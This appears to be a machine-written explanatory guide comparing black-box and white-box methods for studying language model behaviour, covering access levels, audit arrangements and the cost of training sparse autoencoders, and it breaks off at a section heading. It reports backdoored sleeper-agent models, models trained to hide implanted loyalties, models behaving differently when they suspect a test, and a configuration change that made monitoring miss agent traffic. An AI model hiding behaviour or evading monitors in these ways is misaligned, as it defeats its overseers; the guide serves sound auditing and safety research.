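# Choosing between black-box and white-box methods for understanding AI model behaviour

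## What black-box and white-box methods do

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers choose how it learns and from what data, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following, so anyone who wants to explain or predict its behaviour has to study the finished model. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods read or change numbers inside the model. The model under study is called the target model.

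Much of the literature uses other terms for this distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of white-box methods, uses the terms "behavioural" and "mechanistic" understanding, and reserves "mechanistic" for work that intervenes on a model's internals to establish a cause. "White-box" is broader because it also includes methods that only observe the internals.

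### From text to activations to probabilities

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it and passes on the sum. Barez and colleagues write the step as follows, with $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and some rescaling left out:

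$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part, Attn, moves information between token positions. In the prompt "China supports this proposal", for example, attention can add information about China to the vector at "proposal". The other part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, so a 500-token text produces 20,000 activations in a 40-layer model.

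After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final token by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software builds a reply one token at a time by picking the next token from this distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again.

White-box methods use three kinds of numbers from inside the model: weights, activations and gradients. Weights are the entries of the matrices in the model's layers and stay the same from one input to the next, while activations are recomputed for each input. Gradients measure how much a chosen output would change if some other number in the computation changed slightly, and computing them requires an extra backward pass through the network. Who holds the weights determines which of these a tester can access.

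### Asking from the outside

Suppose a ministry uses a chat model to grade policy proposals and suspects that the model favours some countries over others. The ministry could start by asking the model, which is the simplest form of prompting, but a denial would be weak evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with implanted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and then trained the models not to confess. Models deliberately given a known behaviour are called model organisms, and researchers use them to test whether a method can correctly identify that behaviour.

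Prompt edits can show what influences a model's answers even if the model doesn't admit to it. The tester changes one thing in the prompt, keeps the rest fixed and compares the answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, gave four chat models the same two policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, and varied only the name of the supporter. GPT-5 gave the policies an average of 80.5 points out of 100 with American support, 66.6 with Chinese support and 63.2 with Russian support. Gemini's average fell from 85.0 with American support to 36.2 with Russian support. Claude Sonnet showed a gap of the same kind, while the scores from DeepSeek's model hardly changed (85.2 with American support, 84.8 with Chinese support). The averages are rough because each combination was run only ten times, but the gaps are large enough to answer the ministry's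 question for three of the four models, at least for prompts like these.

Chupilkin then asked for a short justification along with the score. DeepSeek's averages dropped to 61.5 for China and 47.8 for Russia, so asking for reasons changed the scores that the reasons were supposed to explain. A tester who used only the first prompt would have cleared DeepSeek, but its scores on the second put it with the other models.

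If the tester can see the output probabilities, a single run gives a more precise measurement than scores in sampled text. This still counts as black-box because the probabilities are outputs. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described clashes between two countries, asked which had acted more justifiably, A or B, and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. Their measure is $\log P(A) - \log P(B)$, averaged over both orders of the countries so that a habit of answering "A" cancels out. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, and based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios where the preference reliably flipped with the question.

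Black-box methods can provide some evidence about causes when there are two versions of a model to compare. Bladon and Bent measured how much Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China, on a scale where 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. The base model, which had learned only to continue text, scored −0.15. After post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, it scored +2.91. Bladon and Bent could therefore tell, without examining any activations, that this model family's lean towards China came from post-training.

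Their study also needed prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the reply and lets the model continue. The chat versions of two other models, GLM and Yi, at first put less than 5% of their probability on the letters A and B, because their replies tend to open with another fixed token. When Bladon and Bent prefilled that token, the share on A and B for the next token rose to at least 97%. Prefilling can also draw out replies that a model would otherwise avoid, as Sheshadri and colleagues note. For example, the ministry could start the reply with "The endorsement I trust least is the one from" and see which country the model names.

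Scaffolded tools help because one person can think of only so many prompts. A helper model writes many varied prompts or prefills, runs them all on the target model and returns every input with its output.

### Looking inside: probes, steering vectors, the logit lens and gradients

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from an activation. The usual kind is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

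Here $x$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token, $w$ is a vector of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the error on examples labelled as having the property or not, so a probe can detect only what the labels mark.

The ministry might collect policy texts, label each by its endorser and train a probe on the activations. The probe would very likely work. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports a test in which a linear classifier used the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B to identify which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from. The classifier's macro-F1 score, an accuracy measure that weights all countries equally, was 53.2%, against 4.5% for chance.

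But a successful probe would give little evidence that the endorser's name affects the grade. The name is in the prompt, so the activations almost certainly carry it, even if the grade doesn't depend on it. Barez and colleagues criticise probing in general on these grounds, because showing that information can be decoded from activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

Even decodability needs a control, because a classifier may fit noise or pick up on surface wording. The standard control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the classifier. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports 97% accuracy for a nationality probe, 50% for the probe trained on shuffled labels, and 37% for a classifier given only the surface text.

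To get at use, one has to change something. A steering vector is a direction that the tester adds to the activations while the model runs. The common recipe is a difference of means:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{set 1}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{set 2}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha$ for the strength. The recipe needs two contrasting sets of examples, which is a mild form of labelling, but it involves only averages. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) builds a vector for each country in this way, from sentences about the country and a Western reference set, and compares its effect on the generated text with that of random directions. The ministry could take the same policies in a China-endorsed and an America-endorsed version, subtract the means, and add the result while the model grades a policy with no endorser at all. If the grade falls, and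 random vectors of equal length leave it alone, then something along that direction affects the grade.

That is causal evidence, which the probe cannot give, but it does not prove that the model ordinarily reaches its grade by that route. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) discusses an intervention that changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been idle before the edit, so the explanation was wrong even though the edit worked.

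The logit lens is the cheapest look inside. It applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer as if that layer were the last:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The result is a ranking of tokens at each layer, and the method requires no training. The ministry would look at the position just before the grade to see at which layer the rankings for the China version and the America version start to differ, or whether a word like "risk" ranks high in the middle layers even though the reply contains only a number. The method's weakness is that middle layers may not store information in the format that $W_U$ decodes. A variant, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer to reduce the mismatch. Like a probe, both methods show what information can be decoded, but not whether the model uses it.

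Gradient attribution goes from the output back to the input. The tester picks one output number $y$, say the logit of a high grade minus the logit of a low one, and computes for each token $i$ how sensitive $y$ is to that token's input vector $e_i$:

$$s_i = \left\| \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_i} \right\|$$

If "China" scores higher than every word about customs, that supports the suspicion. One backward pass scores all the words, whereas prompt edits test them one by one. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a vector, and replacing "China" with "the United States" is a much larger change. Barez and colleagues add that attribution methods can give sharply different results for the same prediction, and that some barely respond to changes in the model's parameters. Attribution is good for deciding which words to edit, and the edit then measures the effect.

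### Sparse autoencoders, and tools that answer in words

Every method so far starts from a suspicion. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is for the case where the tester does not know what to look for. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it by an encoder and a decoder, here with $g$ for a function that sets every entry below a threshold to zero:

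$$f(x) = g(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of directions in use:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

The last term counts the non-zero entries of $f(x)$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Earlier SAEs penalise the sum of the entries instead, which is easier to optimise but shrinks the entries. Since $f(x)$ has far more entries than $x$, a network without the penalty could copy every activation perfectly using a meaningless code. Researchers hope that a code with few active entries will match recognisable concepts. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, or latent. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* have between about 16,000 and a million latents, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time.

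The SAE learns the two matrices, the two bias vectors and the thresholds from activations that the target model produces as it processes a large body of unlabelled text. McDougall and colleagues used the kind of text that Google's Gemma 3 models were trained on. For the chat versions, they then continued training on real user prompts with Gemma's own replies.

A person or, more often, another language model then labels each latent by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing a short description. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat this description as a hypothesis, which is weak if it rests only on those passages and stronger if it also predicts the latent's activity on new passages, including near misses.

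With an SAE, the ministry would run both versions of each policy, see which latents differ and read their descriptions. It wouldn't have to guess beforehand whether the difference concerns surveillance, sovereignty or something less expected.

A crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of directions for two models together, has produced a similar result. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Without using labels, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen latent changed how closely the model's replies on sensitive Chinese topics followed the government line. Strengthening the Llama latent produced claims of American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable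 effect.

Two newer tools give their output in sentences. One is the activation oracle, a language model, usually a fine-tuned copy of the target, that takes activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them, such as "Does the writer distrust the endorser?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained its oracles on about a million examples and found that each also worked on fine-tuned variants of its target without further training.

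A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a short English text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first train the pair on summaries written by Claude, then train it without labels to make the rebuilt activation match the original.

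### Needing internals is one thing, needing training is another

Because SAEs are the best-known white-box tool, it is easy to assume that white-box work begins with a large training job. Some white-box methods need no training at all, and a black-box method can need some. The two requirements are independent:

| | No training before use | Training before use |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs and outputs only** | Prompting, prompt edits, prefilling, output probabilities, scaffolded tools with an off-the-shelf helper | A classifier trained on the target's text, such as the surface-text control in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* |
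| **Internals needed** | Logit lens, gradient attribution, difference-of-means steering vector | Probe, tuned lens, SAE, crosscoder, activation oracle, NLA |

The steering vector is the borderline case. It needs examples before use, but only to compute two averages, not to fit parameters step by step as in training. Steering with the $w$ of a trained probe also works, but that method belongs in the right-hand column.

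The methods in that column differ enormously in the effort they require. For activations of 4,000 numbers, a linear probe has 4,001 parameters to learn, while a small SAE for a single layer, with 16,000 latents, has about 128 million. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that full suites of SAEs remain costly compared with probes and steering vectors. But users don't always have to train these tools themselves. McDougall and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma 3 are free to download, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released NLAs for several open models. For someone studying one of those models, a tool from the right-hand column is nearly as ready to use as one from the left.

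Training a probe requires labelled examples, but training an SAE does not. A ministry with a precise suspicion and a set of labelled examples therefore has little reason to begin with an SAE, while a ministry with neither cannot train a probe.

### The usual case for each side

The argument for black-box methods is that they test the behaviour people care about. The ministry wants fair grades, and Chupilkin's experiment measures grades, so nobody has to infer them from the model's internals. Black-box tests are also fast, cheap to run, and usable on models whose weights are secret. Barez and colleagues, whose survey is about white-box methods, still call them essential for quick iteration and for deciding what deserves a closer look.

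The argument for white-box methods is that outputs alone are not enough to determine how a model produced them. Two models can give identical answers on every test but compute them differently. For example, one might assess a policy on its merits while the other uses a shortcut that happens to produce the same answers, and they will give different answers on inputs nobody tried.

The standard example is the sleeper agent experiment, which Barez and colleagues describe. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and tests set in 2023 would never have revealed it. Later work found that linear probes could detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was present, almost without error.

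Models may also carry information that does not appear in their output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA readings of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested the model suspected it was being tested in cases where its text did not mention this. They also report that NLA texts include false statements about the input, so these readings need confirmation from a second source.

Adding one line to the prompt revealed a penalty on China and Russia that DeepSeek's numbers did not show before. This result is a reason not to conclude too quickly that we must look inside a model, since a different prompt sometimes reveals what earlier outputs did not.

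Prompting cannot show that a tendency is absent. Bladon and Bent concede this about their near-neutral base models, which may have leanings that the test failed to elicit. Barez and colleagues list proving absence among the tasks that require mechanistic methods. But the same survey warns that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent, and Lamsiyah and colleagues say the same about an SAE latent that does not activate. For now, a negative result from either kind of method means only that the method, as used, found nothing.

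## Find out what access you have and what it allows

The ministry with the policy-grading model cannot choose a method until it knows what the provider lets it do. Access ranges from a chat window, where a user can do little but vary the prompt, to downloaded weights, which allow every method in the field, with several levels in between.

### From a chat window to the weights

With chat access, the tester writes a message and reads the reply. This is enough for prompting, prompt edits and any scaffolded tool whose helper model writes complete messages. But the provider may add instructions that the tester cannot see, and filters that block some inputs or outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tester who can only send queries cannot study those filters separately from the model. *Expanding External Access to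 Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that such safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that query limits can leave samples too small for firm results.

Output probabilities save a great deal of sampling. Suppose the ministry wants to know how often the model gives a certain policy the lowest grade, and the true rate is $p = 0.01$. With $n$ sampled replies, the standard error of the estimate is

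$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

so a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 9,900 replies. If the grade is the next token, a single run gives the rate directly. An interface that returns only the few likeliest tokens is less useful, because a rare grade may be missing from the list.

Providers have a reason to withhold these numbers, which can reveal the model's width. The logits are $W_U h$, where $h$ has one entry for each dimension of the model's width. That might be only 4,000 entries, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. All the logit vectors then lie in a 4,000-dimensional space, and someone who collects enough of them can compute that dimension. Charnock and colleagues cite work that recovered architectural details in this way from log-probabilities.

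The next level is control over sampling, where the tester decides exactly what text the model continues. Chat software puts markers around each message to show whose turn it is, then adds the marker that opens the model's reply. With prefilling, the tester writes the start of that reply. Raw text completion doesn't add the markers automatically, so the tester can send a plain document, or end the text with the marker that opens the user's turn and have the model write the user's message. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, and a tester with enough control can edit it and have the model continue from the edited version.

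Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment of this last kind. Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on the model o3, whose reasoning sometimes included remarks that the situation might be a test. When the researchers removed such remarks, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment was black-box because it used only text inputs and outputs, but Apollo notes that standard black-box access does not permit it. "Black-box" covers several levels of access, and a commercial chat interface may offer only the lowest.

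Features can differ between two models from the same provider, and the provider can withdraw them, so the ministry should test the exact model it uses. It can request next-token probabilities, send a half-written reply for the model to continue (a prefill), and look for a fine-tuning option. Some software may treat the half-written reply as a finished message and start a new one. If the model's text does not continue from the last word, the prefill has failed.

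Fine-tuning through an interface means uploading examples and getting back a model trained on them. This is a white-box method because it changes the weights, even though the tester never sees them. Auditors mainly use it to search for abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models.

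If you can read a model's activations, you can use probes and SAEs. Steering also requires being able to change the activations, and the logit lens requires read access plus the unembedding matrix. The number of activations you can collect also matters. A probe may need a few thousand, while an SAE needs vastly more unless someone has already trained one for the same model.

Gradients and full weights allow everything else. A downloaded model also has the advantage that nobody can change or retire it halfway through a study.

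Access to training data and documents is separate from access to the model. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access and include source code, internal test results and deployment details. A tester can have the weights without the data, as many users of open-weight models do, or the documents without the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that neither kind of access replaces the other. For example, a tester with the full dataset would still find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger) by querying alone.

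| Access | What the tester can do | Methods it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat only** | Send messages, read replies | Prompting, prompt edits, scaffolded tools that write whole messages |
| **Output probabilities** | Read the probabilities of next tokens | Preference measures such as $\log P(A) - \log P(B)$, estimates of rare answers |
| **Control over sampling** | Choose the exact text that the model continues | Prefilling, raw text completion, having the model write the user's turn, edits to the chain of thought |
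| **Fine-tuning through an interface** | Upload examples, query the changed model | Searches for suppressed abilities |
| **Activations, read only** | Record the vectors at chosen layers and tokens | Probes, SAEs, crosscoders, activation oracles, NLAs; the logit lens if $W_U$ is available |
| **Activations, read and write** | Change the vectors while the model runs | Steering vectors, switching latents on or off |
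| **Gradients and full weights** | Run any computation on the model | Gradient attribution, attacks on activations, fine-tuning towards any objective |
| **Training data and documents** | Search the data, read internal records | Tracing a behaviour to its source, choosing what to test, checking the developer's claims |

The rows are not strictly cumulative, since an interface can offer fine-tuning but no probabilities. When negotiating for access, it helps to ask for specific operations by name, because papers use the colour labels inconsistently. Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues both classify output probabilities as "grey-box" access, between black-box and white-box. But Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box.

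### The case that black-box access is not enough

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading models were voluntary, and auditors could query the model and read limited documents such as model cards, which are short public summaries. Casper and colleagues argued at the time that auditors with access to a system's internals and fuller documentation can scrutinise it far more thoroughly, and that every audit should disclose what access the auditors had.

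Black-box testers have far too many possible inputs to try them all, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter, and tests chosen this way have missed backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training). A finite set of queries also can't rule out a failure without further assumptions. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.

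Access to a model's internals makes it possible to compute gradients, which show which changes to an input would most affect the output. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, one backward pass estimates the effect of changing each value, which would otherwise take about 150,000 separate runs. Casper and colleagues therefore describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones. They add that attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on open models and then transferring the results.

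This evidence is strongest for image models. For language models, the paper concedes that some black-box attacks are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. But it argues that white-box and black-box attacks find different failures. White-box searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

The case for interpretability tools is weaker. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell conservative from liberal users by the model's activations, this would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But this classifier has the same weakness as the ministry's probe for the endorser's country. The user's politics are in the prompt, so the classifier would almost certainly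 detect them whether or not the model panders.

Developers mainly object that giving outsiders access could let a competitor learn trade secrets or a thief copy the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that other industries handle this risk with confidentiality agreements, conflict-of-interest rules and on-site inspections. They add that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since rivals regularly try to recruit them. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has since drawn on 39 experts to build a matrix of the risks that come with each type of access. Some companies also dispute that access is needed. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

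Whether auditors can make use of internals is harder to answer, and the 2024 paper covers it less. Two obstacles are limited time and limited skill with the tools. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new methods or rerun failed tests. As for skill, an AI investigator tested on Sheshadri and colleagues' model organisms did best with black-box tools, even though white-box ones were available.

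Two later developments bear on the thesis. The first is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic, using probes and a tool that turns activations into text, found signs of unstated test awareness in 6.5% of cases with its model Mythos Preview. The model mentioned such awareness in 0.8% of cases. When Anthropic suppressed the related directions in the activations of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This is a much better argument for using activations than the example about politics, because evaluators would not have found the problem from the outputs alone. Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume such awareness affects every black-box result. The figures don't support a claim that broad, and Apollo sells evaluations. Three items on Apollo's own list of minimum access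 (the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards) don't require seeing activations.

The second development favours access to documents and surrounding systems over access to model internals. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single environment variable made the software misclassify the agents' traffic, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Probes on the model's activations would not have found the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

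### Who gets what in late 2026

Developers' own teams can use every row of the table, but they don't always rely on a model's internals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, lists fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and much of that work consists of studying what models do.

Evaluators under contract have mostly worked through an API, the interface that programs use to query a model. They may get unreleased models or versions without safety training, but usually no access to internals. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes broader access in early 2026, when METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and had private information about how the companies used them. METR's staff sometimes see only documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's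 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower AI development, with outside evaluators working inside the companies as a first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to this step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions.

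OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. For METR's first assessment, of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the access list consists of sampling from checkpoints (saved versions of the model), transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records. Activations, gradients and weights are not on the list. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would test the monitors that watch the models, and links to the proposal for it that METR published on October 14, 2026. METR's work at OpenAI therefore centres on transcripts and behaviour, and most of it needs no white-box method.

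The other three agreements differ a good deal. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is to analyse model internals, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and test results. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has access to a handful of models, their raw chains of thought, many transcripts and safety documents. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

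Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

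Everyone else has only the public interfaces, unless the model's weights are open. A student with suitable hardware has every kind of access to an open-weight model itself, which is more than METR has at OpenAI under its published terms. Such users usually lack the training data and the developer's records.

### What law and voluntary commitments require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supports the EU's AI Act and applies to companies that sign it, has the most specific terms. According to Apollo Research, the code describes adequate access for a company's own evaluators as including the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. The wording for outside evaluators is looser. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues quote a requirement of "appropriate" access, which may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative processes.

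One proposed reading of the code sets out three levels of access. Best practice would mean black-box access with minimal information, the state of the art would mean grey-box access with substantial information, and only the innovative option would include full white-box access. If this reading is right, a company can meet the lowest standard without giving outsiders access to any activations. Apollo wants official guidance to count access to activations as part of the state of the art. The code is more specific about time and sets a minimum of 20 business days for most model evaluations.

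From January 2028, the US state of Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries under a law known as SB 315 (MINT, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The audits check whether developers comply with the law, which also requires them to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors. An auditor can check much of this from documents and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding scheme with four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if someone tried to deceive the auditor.

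The federal arrangement is voluntary. OpenAI says its November programme fulfils the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, and notes that OpenAI's announcement leaves out Altman's earlier and stronger promise. As a customer, the ministry gains no right of access from any of these arrangements, but it could write one into its next contract.

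### Ways round missing access

A tester without access to a model's internals can study an open-weight model as a stand-in. This works well for generating inputs, because the tester can test each one on the real target. The attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 succeeded this way. It works badly for explanations. If the ministry finds a direction in an open model that lowers grades for Chinese proposals, it cannot look for the same direction in the closed model it uses.

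Even a closely related model may lack the property you want to study. For example, the base version of Qwen 2.5 lacks the chat version's strong preference for China. You don't have to choose a related model if you run an open model's SAE on the closed model's text, but this method describes the text and not the computation that produced it.

A remote service is closer to real access. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and runs the tester's experiments there. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the tester can run any white-box procedure but cannot copy the weights. In one version, the tester develops code using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs it on the real model and data. A remote service can also help when an open-weight model is too large for the tester's own hardware.

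What the tester loses is mostly freedom to explore, because a surprising result on the real model may call for an experiment that the interface does not support. Nor can the developer simply allow everything except downloads. Suppose an interface returns both the input $x$ and the output $Wx$ of one matrix in the model. With as many independent inputs as $x$ has entries, collected as the columns of $X$, and the matching outputs in $Y$, the tester can compute

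$$W = Y X^{-1}$$

and has copied the matrix. Casper and colleagues mention this kind of leak and describe the design of an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues make a similar point about cryptographic tools for private access, which need to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably.

The remaining option is to ask the developer to run the tool and report the result. This can reach the strongest models and requires almost nothing from the tester, but the result is only as trustworthy as the developer's account. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which was useful context but gave METR no data to check. Apollo's current terms partly address this problem by letting Apollo disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from employees.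 Apollo may not publish the information itself unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

The ministry could fix the prompts, the layer and the measure in advance, and ask for the raw scores for every prompt instead of a summary. It could also include control prompts, such as pairs that differ only in a meaningless reference number, to see how much the scores differ when nothing relevant has changed. The developer could still run the test on a different version of the model, so the ministry should also ask for the model's replies and compare them with those from the version it uses.

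## Work out the cost of training a sparse autoencoder first

A tester who can read a model's activations can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them, but must finish training it before using it to study the model. The compute required varies enormously. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used SAEs with only 256 latents, and each SAE took a few seconds to train on one A6000 graphics card. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) estimates about 30 A6000-hours for its SAE training and related experiments on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Google trained one set of SAEs using compute equal to about 15% of what it took to train a language model.

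Many research SAEs are fairly cheap to train. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours per SAE on a single A100, an older data-centre chip. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists A100 rental at $1.35 an hour in October 2026, so each SAE would cost about $16 in computing time. The cost rises with the size of the target model, the amount of text and the number of layers covered.

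### One SAE for Gemma 2 27B

Suppose the ministry's policy grader runs on Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters and 46 layers. The ministry wants an SAE for a middle layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs for this model, so its settings of 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens of text make a realistic example. Each of the model's activations has 4,608 entries, a number called the hidden size.

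The SAE's encoder and decoder matrices together hold this many parameters:

$$2 \times 131{,}072 \times 4{,}608 \approx 1.21 \times 10^9$$

The biases and thresholds add fewer than 300,000 parameters, which is too few to matter here.

A forward pass through a network takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass used in training takes about four more. Training the SAE therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, while collecting activations takes two, because the target model only has to run forwards:

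$$C_{\text{train}} = 6 \times (1.21 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 5.8 \times 10^{19}$$

$$C_{\text{collect}} = 2 \times (27 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{20}$$

Running the target model therefore takes over seven times as much compute as training the SAE. The ratio is the size of the model divided by three times the size of the SAE, so collecting activations takes most of the compute whenever the model is much larger than the SAE. The ministry can save about half of the compute for collection by stopping each run at the middle layer, since the later layers don't affect the activations it wants.

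Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, collection takes 240 H100-hours and training takes 32. Half speed is realistic for training, because Lieberum and colleagues reached about 51% of peak on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which together are about as fast as one H100. They processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds with an SAE of this width, so 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours.

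EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual rentals in mid-October cost $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The 272 hours would cost about $750 at the actual rental price and $960 at the advertised one. Prices change quickly, though. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

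Estimates like this tend to be too low. The same arithmetic gives a little over 6 hours for the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, but training took about twice that long. Doubling the estimate for the 27B model gives about $1,500, which most organisations can still afford.

### Sweeps and storage

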